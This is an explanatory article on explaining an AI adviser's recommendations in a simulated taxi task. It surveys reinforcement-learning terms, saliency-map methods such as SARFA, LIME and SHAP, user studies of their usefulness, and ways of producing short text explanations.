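# Combining saliency maps and short text to explain an AI adviser's recommendations in sequential decisions

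## What does an AI adviser in repeated decisions need to explain?

An AI adviser recommends an action at each step of a task, and a person makes the choice. Such advisers often help with sequential decisions, in which each action changes the situation for the next choice. A taxi driver looking for passengers makes decisions of this kind, as does an operator flying an aircraft over a forest fire. Many of these advisers run on neural networks, and people cannot read the reason for a recommendation directly from a neural network. Researchers have therefore developed explanations to accompany the advice. Some are pictures, usually maps with coloured cells, and others are text. A combined explanation shows a map and text about the same advice, and the text may be only a short list.

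### The taxi task

*ADESSE* (Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues, 2024) studies an adviser for a simulated taxi. The city is a 20-by-20 grid. Each step represents ten minutes, and a shift lasts 54 steps, or nine hours. At each step the taxi stays where it is or moves up to two cells horizontally, vertically or diagonally. The driver earns 10 points for dropping off a passenger and loses 1 for each step spent driving empty. The driver wants as many points as possible by the end of the shift.

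The terms for such tasks come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. The state is the situation at one step, which here includes the taxi's cell, the time, and the requests and free taxis across the city. An action is to move or stay put. The reward is the 10 or −1 that follows each action. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

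A Q-value is the total future reward an agent expects if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

where *s* is the state, *a* the action, π the policy and *r* with the subscript *t* the reward *t* steps from now. The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over everything chance might bring. The discount γ makes later rewards count a little less. Schleibaum and colleagues set it at 0.99, so a drop-off on the last step of a shift still counts, from the first step, for 5.9 of its 10 points.

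An invented example shows why later rewards matter. A taxi driver can head for a nearby cell or a more distant one. Heading for the nearby cell brings a drop-off on the second step, but the ride ends in a quiet suburb and four empty steps follow. The rewards are −1, 10, −1, −1, −1 and −1, which total 5.0 after discounting. Heading for the distant cell brings two empty steps, a drop-off in the centre, another empty step, a second drop-off and a final empty step. The rewards are −1, −1, 10, −1, 10 and −1, which total 15.5 after discounting. A policy that picks the action with the highest Q-value therefore heads for the distant cell, even though both moves have the same immediate reward and the nearby cell brings a drop-off sooner.

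The first of the adviser's two parts is a neural network that predicts the number of pick-up requests in every cell for the next step. Its 20 inputs for each cell are the cell's position, the requests there now and 10, 20 and 30 minutes ago, the number of points of interest, the hour, minute, weekday and month, eight weather readings, and whether the day is a public holiday. Schleibaum and colleagues trained and validated the network on 186 million New York taxi trips from 2015 and 2016, and on test data its predictions were off by 1.26 trips per cell on average. The records include only trips that took place, so they omit people who gave up waiting for a taxi.

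A reinforcement-learning policy then turns the prediction into advice. It uses the predicted requests and the number of available taxis in each cell, and the taxi's own position, to recommend a move. The driver follows the recommendation or does something else, and ten minutes later the adviser starts again from the new state.

People may not use an AI adviser even when its advice helps. In December 2019, about 500 taxi drivers in Yokohama could use AI Navi for free. The application predicts demand and shows a suggested route on a map, with dots where customers are likely. Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues found in *AI, Skill, and Productivity* (2022) that it cut the time drivers spent searching for a passenger by 5% on average, and by 7% among less skilled drivers. But drivers had it switched on in only 5% of their searches, and 319 of the 520 drivers in the data never tried it. The researchers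 thought reluctance to adopt new technology might be one reason, according to the University of Tokyo's *AI narrows the productivity gap* (2025). The trial did not compare versions with and without explanations, so we don't know whether explanations would have persuaded more drivers to use it.

### Three questions inside "why go there?"

When a two-part adviser recommends moving two cells north and the driver asks why, the question can mean at least three things.

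The driver may doubt the forecast and ask why the network predicts so many requests in that cell. An answer lists the inputs that mattered, such as a busy half hour or the time of day. This is useful because the driver often has information that the network lacks. For example, none of the 20 inputs covers events, so if the last half hour was busy because a concert had just ended, the driver can discount a prediction that relies on that half hour.

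A driver who accepts the forecast may still wonder what other information the policy had. It received predicted requests and available taxis, but nothing about a closed road or the driver's wish to finish the shift near home. A natural way to show this is a picture of the city that displays the policy's inputs, so the driver can compare them with conditions on the street.

The driver may also want to know where the move leads. The recommended cell may hold few passengers and make sense only as a stop on the way to a better one. To answer this, the explanation has to show what the policy would do next. It also helps to show what the policy would do from other cells, because the driver may decline the move and end up in one of them.

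An explanation that treats the adviser as a single black box does not separate these questions. It can show the driver that recent requests in one cell pushed the advice north, but not what forecast those requests produced or what the policy would recommend on arrival. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues find the same gap in methods borrowed from one-off decisions. Listing the features behind an action does not show how the action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent plans to handle the consequences.

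*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) divides the problem differently, into explaining an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes. These predictions are estimates of quantities such as future reward. The taxi adviser's forecast of requests is instead an input that the policy receives from another network, so it needs its own question.

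### What a series of decisions adds

Delayed reward makes good advice hard to recognise, because a sound move can look like a mistake for half an hour while a poor one can bring an immediate reward. In *Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021) built a game in which players manage a virtual kitchen, and drew simple tips from a trained policy. The tips captured strategies that players find hard to learn by themselves because the decisions come in sequence, and players who received them performed better.

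Drivers have little time at each step, and reading time adds up. If each explanation takes one minute to read, a driver spends 54 minutes reading over a full shift. A hurried driver may also rely more on the advice. In the pathology experiment in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), average agreement with AI advice was 0.49 without a time limit and 0.55 with one, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a small descriptive difference between separate estimates, so it is at most weak evidence about drivers.

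The value of a recommendation can also depend on later moves that the driver may not make. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) gives a small example, adapted here to a taxi driver. The driver's habitual route earns a discounted total of 0.5. The adviser recommends a detour through an unfamiliar district, which is worth 0.55 if the driver also takes the recommended way out. The driver's own habit in that district leads to a dead end, where the driver loses a point at every later step. If the driver follows each recommendation with a probability of one half, the expected total falls to 0.275, little more than half of what habit alone would earn. The advice is better than having no adviser only if the driver follows it more than 95% of the time.

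Following the adviser half the time can also help. If the driver's own way out of the district is better than the adviser's, this mixture earns 0.775, more than the driver or the adviser would earn alone. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet did not study explanations, but their example suggests that an explanation should show when a move is half of a two-step plan, so that the driver can take both steps or neither.

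Finally, trust changes as users see the outcomes of their decisions. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) models a user who decides alone, revises the decision after seeing the AI's advice, and updates trust after learning whether the final decision was right. This feedback had a large effect in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), in which people discussed five reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with a consistently right adviser 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, respectively.

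Those questions had definite answers and did not affect one another. A taxi driver gets less informative feedback, because an empty step may follow sound advice. A driver who overrides a recommendation never finds out what the recommended cell would have brought. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a similar problem in a theoretical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan, where a rational person who sees outcomes only after choosing to act can fail indefinitely to learn how good a machine's advice is.

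Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what a person does with the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measure reliance. Appropriate reliance is following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. How often people agree with the AI does not show whether they rely on it appropriately. A driver who accepts everything from an adviser that is right nine times in ten will do well overall but still over-rely on the advice that is wrong. In the taxi task, a recommendation is wrong if another move had a higher expected return, not merely if the next step came up empty. A researcher can estimate expected return in a simulation, but a driver cannot observe it.

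### Two kinds of coloured grid

An attribution is a number that measures how much one input feature contributed to a model's output. Researchers obtain it in several ways, such as altering the input and recording how the output changes. A saliency map is a picture in which each part of the input is coloured by its attribution. An index heatmap is a map coloured by a quantity in the task, such as demand per taxi. In the taxi task both are 20-by-20 grids of coloured cells, so a driver could easily mistake one for the other.

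On an index heatmap of demand per taxi, a cell on the far side of the city with eight predicted requests and two free taxis has a high value of four. The same cell may be almost blank on a saliency map, because it is out of reach and its numbers barely affected the recommended move. A cell next to the driver's with no requests and five idle taxis has an index of zero, but its attribution may be large if those idle taxis are why the policy recommended going elsewhere. A driver who reads the saliency map as a map of demand could then head for the cell the policy had recommended against.

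| | Saliency map | Index heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| A strong colour means | this cell's input had a large influence on the advice | this cell scores high or low on a task measure |
| Needed to draw it | the inputs and the model's response to them | predicted requests and counts of available taxis |
| If designers retrain the policy and keep the same forecast | the map can change | the map stays the same |
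| Number per step in the taxi task | five, for different input features | one |

The index does not depend on the policy's response, so an index heatmap alone shows the information available to the policy but not how much weight each cell received. A saliency map shows that weight, but doesn't show whether the cell was a good place to be.

Explanations also differ in how many situations they cover. A local explanation covers one decision in one state, as a saliency map for the current recommendation does. A policy-level explanation covers what the agent would do across many states, for example by marking the recommended move in every cell of the grid. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) adds an intermediate target, a particular sequence of interactions between agent and environment. A local explanation suits the taxi driver who doubts one forecast, but a driver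 who wants to know what happens after making or refusing the move needs something closer to a policy-level explanation.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Whatever its format, an explanation can be convincing without being accurate. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithful explanations, which reflect how the model reached its output, from plausible ones, which people find convincing whether or not they are faithful. For example, a separate text generator that learns from explanations written by people will tend to produce sentences that sound right but may not describe the model. Faithfulness is also harder to check than plausibility, because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. Researchers rely on indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, according to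 *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in an earlier survey also titled *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, warn that plausible but invalid reasons may raise trust in an agent without justification. Schleibaum and colleagues assume that their adviser seeks the highest expected return and does not deceive the driver, but this assumption covers only the advice, not its explanation. For example, the text might attribute a forecast of high demand to Friday evening when the network relied on requests from the past ten minutes. Most drivers would accept that reason because Friday evenings are usually busy. If those requests came from a single departing crowd, the text would draw the driver's attention away from the one input worth questioning.

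## How is a saliency map of an agent's decision made, and what do people learn from it?

The method used to make a saliency map determines what it can show. Saulières sorts the methods for reinforcement-learning agents into three groups. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each input. Attention methods use the weights that a component of the network gives to different parts of the input. Designers usually have to train that component together with the agent, as *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2024) points out, so it cannot explain an adviser that already exists. Perturbation methods change part of the input and measure how much the output changes. They work without access to the inside of the network, so they suit an existing adviser. Researchers have tried most of these methods on Atari 2600 video games, where the agent's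 input is the image on the screen.

### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small patch of the screen and measure how much the agent's output changes. The blurred image is

$$I'_t = I_t + M \odot (A - I_t)$$

where *I* with the subscript *t* is the current frame, *A* is a blurred copy of the whole frame, and *M* is a mask with values near 1 around the pixel (*i*, *j*) and near 0 far from it. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The result is blurred around the chosen pixel and sharp everywhere else. In the game of Pong, a blur over the ball spreads out its pixels, so the network has less information about where the ball is.

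The agent's network then processes both the original and the blurred frame. The saliency of the patch is

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \right\rVert^2$$

where π with the subscript *u* stands for the network's raw scores for the available actions, before it turns them into probabilities. *I′* is the same sequence of frames with the current one blurred. Greydanus and colleagues repeat this for every fifth pixel in each direction, which comes to 256 patches on their 80-by-80 frames, and colour the screen with the results. A similar formula, with the agent's estimate of future reward in place of the action scores, gives a map of what mattered for that estimate.

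Squaring the difference removes its sign. Suppose an agent scores three actions at 2, 1 and 0 and picks the first. If blurring one patch changes the scores to 1, 1.5 and 0, the saliency is half the sum of the squared changes, or (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. If blurring another patch changes them to 3, 0.5 and 0, the saliency is also 0.625. The first patch supported the chosen action and the second counted against it, but both get the same colour.

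Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, kept the sign. Their method finds whole objects on the screen, such as a ghost or a cherry, and paints over one at a time with the background colour. The object's saliency is

$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

where *s* with the subscript *o* is the screen without the object. A positive value means that the object raised the Q-value of the chosen action, and a negative value means that it lowered it.

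To test their method, Greydanus and colleagues built agents with a known flaw. They added pixels at the top of the screen that gave away an expert agent's move, and trained some agents on these frames. Control agents saw random values in the same pixels. Both kinds played at or above human level and looked alike in play, but their saliency maps were clearly different. The researchers then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. The share of students who picked the control agent as the one with the more robust strategy rose from 35.5% without maps to 58.1% with them. All the students saw the videos without maps first, so the second viewing may explain part of the gain. The flaw was also in one visible spot, which is the easiest case for a map.

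### SARFA: asking about one action

Both of these older methods can highlight things that have little to do with the chosen move. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from chess, where White's bishop move traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the tactic, but removing it makes White's position worse whatever White plays, so both methods mark it as important. They can also mark a black pawn whose removal would only make a different move more attractive.

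Puri and colleagues' method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), corrects for both problems. It first turns the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)}}$$

Here *â* is the chosen action, and the sum runs over all available actions *b*. The method then removes one feature, which gives the state *s′*, and computes how much the chosen action's share falls:

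$$\Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

Puri and colleagues call this part specificity. Removing White's queen lowers all the Q-values by about the same amount, so the shares hardly change and Δp stays near zero.

The other part, relevance, checks whether the removal reshuffled the remaining actions. SARFA leaves out the chosen action, computes the shares of the others before and after the removal, and measures the difference between the two sets with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when they are identical. The method converts the divergence into a number between 0 and 1 and combines it with the drop by taking their harmonic mean:

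$$K = \frac{1}{1+D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

A harmonic mean is low whenever either of its parts is low.

In an invented example from the taxi task, the adviser recommends north, and a designer wants to know how much the predicted requests in one cell mattered. North has a share of 0.7 with all inputs and 0.3 without that cell's requests, so Δp is 0.4. The only two other moves split the remainder equally before the removal and about 84 to 16 afterwards. The divergence is then 0.25 and *K* is 0.8, so the saliency is 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 divided by 1.2, or 0.53. If north's share fell by the same amount but the split between the other two moves changed much more, so that *K* was only 0.2, the saliency would be 0.27.

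The shares depend on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten would not change the best move in any state, but it would push the shares towards 0 and 1, which would change the map. A designer using SARFA on a new task therefore has to check that the Q-values are on a sensible scale.

Puri and colleagues tested the maps on 40 chess players, who attempted 15 puzzles with different maps or none. Players solved 72% of the puzzles with SARFA maps, 57% without a map, 41% with maps made by the method of Greydanus and colleagues, and 25% with maps made by the method of Iyer and colleagues. Puri and colleagues describe the Iyer maps as marginally better than no map, but their own figures show the opposite, and they report no significance tests. The study suggests that a map highlighting the wrong things can be worse than no map. It does not show that SARFA helps people understand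 an agent, because a map of the pieces behind the best move also hints at the solution.

They also asked three strong players to mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA's maps agreed with these marks better than the older maps did. This is evidence that the maps are plausible but not that they are faithful, since a chess program may not rely on the pieces a person would mark.

### LIME and SHAP: removing several things at once

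SARFA removes one feature at a time, so it can miss features that work together. Suppose two neighbouring cells to the north are busy, and either is enough for the adviser to recommend north. The share for north is 0.8 if at least one of the cells is present and 0.2 if both are removed. Removing only one leaves the share at 0.8, so both cells stay blank on the map, although together they are the whole reason for the advice.

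LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, avoids this by removing random combinations. It first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as patches of similar pixels in a photograph. It then makes many variants of the input, each with some parts switched off, and runs the model on all of them. Finally, it fits a simple linear model *g* to the results:

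$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) = \sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

The model being explained is *f*, the original input is *x*, and *z* is a variant of that input. The linear model receives the variant as a list *z′* of parts switched on or off. Here π is the weight of a variant, not a policy. It equals exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance between the variant and the original, so variants close to the original count most. The term Ω keeps the explanation short by limiting the number of parts with nonzero weights. The linear model's weights are the attributions, and they can be positive or negative.

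In the example of the two busy cells, LIME gives both cells a positive weight, but a linear formula cannot express that either cell is enough by itself. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that when a model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest showing the user the size of the errors in the fit, which gives some warning of this.

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. The attribution of feature *i* is

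$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all features and *f*(*S*) is the output the model would give on average if only the features in *S* were known. In words, one adds the features in some order, notes how much the output changes when feature *i* joins, and averages over all possible orders. In the taxi example, whichever busy cell joins first raises the share for north by 0.6, and the other adds nothing. Each cell comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.3.

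The two values add up to 0.6, the difference between the output with both cells and the output with neither. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that have it along with two other reasonable properties: an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME can violate these conditions because its designers chose its weights by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee derive different weights that make the same kind of regression produce Shapley values.

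An exact calculation is rarely practical, because 20 features have more than a million subsets. The usual approximations sample some of the subsets and assume that the features are independent. The features in the taxi task are not independent, because the numbers of requests now and ten minutes ago tend to rise and fall together. The calculation therefore includes many combinations of values that never occur in the city.

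All five perturbation methods face the problem of what to put in place of a removed input. Blurring suits a screen image, but in a grid of taxi counts, a zero means that a cell has no free taxis. Replacing a count with zero therefore changes the information rather than hiding it, and could make the cell look more attractive. Puri and colleagues describe the reverse problem in chess, where SARFA removes pieces and so cannot show that an empty square mattered. A taxi map made this way would not highlight a district with no requests, even if the lack of requests were the reason for going elsewhere.

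### What the map leaves out

A strong colour often does not show which way an input pushed the decision. Greydanus and colleagues' maps lose the direction by squaring, and SARFA's scores run only from 0 to 1. Iyer and colleagues' method, LIME and SHAP keep a plus or minus sign, but a sign does not show which action the input favoured. *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the example of Pac-Man, in which the player eats food in a maze and avoids ghosts. Food to the north probably draws the agent north, and a ghost in the same place would push it away. The paper therefore proposes attaching an action, rather than a number, to each feature.

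The map also doesn't show why a cell mattered. In the taxi task, a coloured cell shows that the cell's numbers mattered, but the driver still has to guess whether the forecast was high, the competition was low or the cell was merely on the way to somewhere else. Maps are also poorly suited to reasons that have no location. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, note that a map cannot point to the contrast or brightness of a whole photograph. Similarly, the hour in the taxi task is the same in every cell, so a map is an awkward way to show that the forecast depended on it.

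Each map explains one action, so a driver who wonders why the adviser did not recommend east needs a second map for that action. When Puri and colleagues drew maps for the three best moves in one chess position, a pawn that mattered for one move did not stand out for the other two. Zuo and colleagues' system, VisionMask, trains a separate network to draw a map for every available action. The user can then compare actions but has more to look at.

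A saliency map is a local explanation and contains no information about the future. If an adviser recommends a poor cell because it leads to a good one, the map may colour both cells without showing which comes first.

### One map for every input

One saliency map can cover a game screen because the screen is a single image. But the taxi policy receives several grids of numbers, and LIME produces a map for each type of input. Schleibaum and colleagues warn that this can overwhelm people when there are many inputs. The five maps for one recommendation contain 2,000 coloured cells, and the driver would see 270 maps over a 54-step shift. The forecasting network has 20 inputs per cell, so explaining it in the same way would take 20 maps for each prediction.

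The driver also has to combine the maps. A cell can be strongly coloured for predicted requests and faintly for available taxis, and neither map shows its total effect. Adding the maps together would give one picture but hide whether requests or competing taxis mattered. Ribeiro and colleagues argue more generally that nobody can be expected to understand a prediction from hundreds or thousands of contributing features, even if every weight is open to inspection, so they limit the length of the explanation.

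### Testing the stories people draw from maps

A saliency map doesn't include the reasons for an agent's decision, so viewers infer them. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents that researchers in 11 papers had based on saliency maps. Of these, 40 offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but the researchers had backed only three with further experiments.

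Atrey and colleagues then tested three such interpretations by changing the game itself. In Breakout, good players dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel, and many people conclude that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, a tunnel elsewhere in the wall should also be highlighted. When the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the highlight weakened for shifts in one direction and strengthened for shifts in the other. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the original pattern. The agent's response depended on where the tunnel was, so the maps did not support the conclusion that it had learned to aim at tunnels in general.

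The second story came from Amidar, a maze game. The score on the screen was often as salient as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to find its way. The researchers froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent earned less, to varying degrees, but the saliency of the score varied over time almost as it had before, so the maps gave almost no indication of when changing the score would harm play.

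The third story came from the same game. Enemies near the player seemed more salient, as if the agent watched them in order to escape. But over 1,000 frames, distance and saliency had at most a weak relationship, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect.

The researchers concluded that saliency maps help people form hypotheses about an agent but do not explain it by themselves. They studied small game-playing agents, and their results do not prove that every explanation people draw from a map is false. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers still typically make maps for one agent in a few situations and interpret them by eye. The paper instead measures attention patterns systematically.

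Researchers also test maps by showing the agent only the highlighted parts of the screen and checking whether it still picks the same action. Zuo and colleagues ran this test in six environments. In Ms. Pacman, a version of Pac-Man, the agent made the same choice 42% of the time with SARFA maps, 85% with LIME and 99% with VisionMask. In a highway-driving simulation the figures were 98%, 78% and 98%, so a method that does badly in one task may do well in another. VisionMask has an advantage in this test because its training rewards maps that lead the agent to the same action.

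### What viewers can predict

Iyer and colleagues asked 40 people to predict the next move of an agent playing Ms. Pacman. Everyone watched short clips. Before predicting, half the participants saw three screenshots from the end of the clip, and the other half saw object saliency maps of the same frames. The map group was right 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, which is not a significant difference.

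The results behind these averages varied widely across the ten situations. In one, the agent could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some dots. Three quarters of the screenshot group expected it to go for the cherry, as a person might. In the map group, 60% correctly predicted that it would go down, and many pointed to the dots that the map had highlighted. But the screenshot group did better in another situation, and the researchers picked out these cases after seeing the results. The maps also didn't show the maze walls or identify the objects, as the screenshots did. The study therefore compared maps with screenshots and didn't test whether adding a map to a screenshot helps.

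Alqaraawi and colleagues found a small benefit from saliency maps in a task without sequential decisions. They asked 64 people to study example images and then predict whether an image classifier would recognise a cat or a horse in a new, similar photograph. People who saw saliency maps of the examples were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't. The maps also changed what people noticed. Features that a map could highlight, such as ears and legs, made up 84% of the features mentioned by people who saw maps and 55% of those mentioned by people who didn't. But noticing these features did little to improve their predictions, and across all groups people correctly predicted the classifier's mistakes less than half of the time.

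A newer experiment tested whether people could identify an agent's goal from an explanation. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman with different rewards. One earned points for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and the ghosts they make edible, and a third for staying alive. The fourth lost points for staying alive, so it tried to die quickly. Each of 100 participants saw a game situation with an explanation and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Random guesses would be correct 25% of the time.

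Every participant answered four questions with each of four types of explanation. These were a SARFA map, a sentence naming the agent's next action, text combined with a figure of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps, and a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Answers given with confidence | Correct among confident answers | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
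|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARFA map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |
| Text naming the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Text and figure of expected rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Video | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |

With the maps, people did no better than guessing. Their mistakes had a pattern, because the most common answer for each of the four goals was wrong. For example, most people thought the agent that was trying to die was eating dots or had some other sensible aim. Towers and colleagues suggest that a map works only if the features people think matter for a goal are the ones the network uses.

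The text and figure did better overall, but mainly for one goal. Half of the time, people recognised the agent that was trying to die, because it was the only one that expected negative rewards. For the other three goals, their accuracy was close to chance. Only the video led to better-than-chance accuracy for all four goals.

The two most successful explanations contained information about the future, while the other two concerned only the next action, so the ranking does not show that video is a better format than a map, or that words are better than colours. Someone who wants to know an agent's goal needs information about the future. A taxi driver already knows that the adviser is trying to earn points, so a map might still help with a narrower question, such as which cells mattered for a particular move. Nobody in the experiment saw a map together with text, and there was no group without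 an explanation. Some participants also said that the explanations or the task confused them.

The findings on confidence suggest that asking users whether they like an explanation is a poor way to evaluate it. Participants were confident in nearly half of their answers about the maps, but only 24% of those answers were right. With the text naming the next action, those who felt very confident were right 21% of the time, less often than those who felt unconfident. Participants rated their understanding of this text almost as highly as their understanding of the video, although they were right about half as often with the text. They gave their lowest rating to the text and figure, which came second in accuracy.

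Many studies of saliency maps rely on ratings of this kind. For instance, Zuo and colleagues showed VisionMask's maps to 63 people and reported that over 89% found them helpful for understanding the agent's decisions. They did not test whether participants could predict what the agent would do.

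## How is a short text about an agent's advice produced?

Viewers of a saliency map have to work out why the coloured parts mattered. A short text can list the inputs and the direction in which they influenced the decision. Researchers have produced such texts in four main ways.

| Route | Starts from | What chooses the words | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked list | attributions | a sorting rule | a few feature names, perhaps with plus or minus signs |
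| Template | attributions, Q-values or facts about the task | a sentence with gaps, written in advance | one sentence in fixed wording |
| Rationale model | the state and the action | a network trained on what people said while playing | a sentence that a player might have said |
| Large language model | the output of an explanation tool and a description of the task | the language model | a paragraph that also interprets the result |

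### A ranked list

The simplest text is a list of the features with the largest attributions. A program sorts the features by the absolute value of their attributions, so that features that weigh strongly against the output can also make the list, and keeps the first few. It then replaces the names used in the code with names a user would recognise.

In an invented example, the taxi adviser's forecasting network predicts many requests in one cell, and only five inputs have attributions other than zero. They are the requests in the cell now (+0.40), the requests ten minutes ago (+0.25), rain (−0.10), the hour (+0.03) and the number of points of interest (+0.02). Their absolute values add up to 0.80. The top two make up 81% of this total and the top three 94%. A list of three would be:

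1. Requests in this cell now (raise the forecast)
2. Requests ten minutes ago (raise the forecast)
3. Rain (lowers the forecast)

Listing only the top two attributions leaves out rain, the only reason against the forecast. The five signed attributions add up to +0.60, but the top two add up to +0.65, so the shorter list makes the case for the cell look slightly stronger than it was. Leaving out rain matters more in practice, because many drivers would expect rain to bring more customers, and the two-item list doesn't show them that the network treated it as a reason to expect fewer. With the third item included, a driver can ask whether the network got this wrong.

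A designer could instead keep adding features until the list covers 90% of the total weight, which would include rain here, or could always include the strongest reason against the advice. Adding the hour and the points of interest would help little. Their attributions are so close that their order could change if the program re-estimated them from a different sample.

### A template

A template is a sentence with gaps for the program to fill. With the attributions above, a template for high forecasts might produce the sentence "The forecast for this cell is high mainly because of current requests and requests ten minutes ago, although rain lowers it." If the program stops at two features, the sentence ends at "ten minutes ago" and leaves out the effect of rain. The designer also needs other templates, such as one for low forecasts or one for cases where no feature counted against the forecast.

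A template can also use Q-values. In the earlier example of two possible moves, it could produce the sentence "Heading for the distant cell should earn 15.5 points, compared with 5.0 for the nearby one." This shows how much better the distant cell is but not why.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) built their sentences from concepts that people use to describe a task. Their system responds when a user suggests a different plan, for instance by asking why the character in the video game Montezuma's Revenge jumps over a skull instead of walking left. People first supply concepts such as "skull on the left", and the researchers train a classifier to recognise each one in the game's state.

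If the user's plan fails at some action, the program lists the concepts absent from the state where it failed. It then samples nearby states in which the action works, and crosses off any concept absent from one of them. Any concept left is probably a precondition of the action. For the skull, the program explains that moving left failed because the condition "no skull on the left" was false. If the user's plan works but costs more, the program finds the lowest cost it has observed for an action when a certain concept is present. This gives sentences such as "attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500".

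The classifiers make mistakes and the samples are limited, so the program also calculates the probability that each explanation is correct. One correct explanation received a probability of only 0.51 because its concept was present in most states, so finding it wherever the action worked was weak evidence. A designer can withhold explanations whose probability falls below a chosen threshold.

Users preferred these sentences to shorter ones that gave only the failed action or the costs, by 19 to 1 for failed plans and 16 to 4 for costly ones. Sreedharan and colleagues also compared the text with saliency maps in a version of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes a box to a target, where the player had to turn on a switch before pushing. Players who tried to push too early saw either a sentence naming the missing condition or a saliency map whose highlighted area included the switch.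 The 23 people in the text group took 44 seconds and 36 steps on average to finish the game, while the 25 in the map group took 134 seconds and 53 steps. Nobody saw the text and map together. The text group also had more information, because the sentence stated the rule while the map showed only a location, so the result shows that stating the rule helps, but not that words are better than pictures.

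### A model trained on what players said

In *Rationalization* (2017), Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues recorded people thinking aloud as they played Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a busy road. They used the recordings to train a network that translates a state and an action into a sentence, much as other networks translate French into English. A follow-up from the same group, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), lists the network's inputs as a representation of the game, the frog's position, its latest action and the number of lives left. One part of the network encodes these inputs, and another produces the sentence word by word. A typical output might be "I moved left because a car was coming."

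In the 2017 experiments, people found the generated sentences more satisfying than the alternatives. But the network doesn't take the agent's Q-values or attributions as input, so if two agents made the same move in the same state for different reasons, it would produce the same sentence for both. Its text is faithful only if the agent's reasons happen to match the players'.

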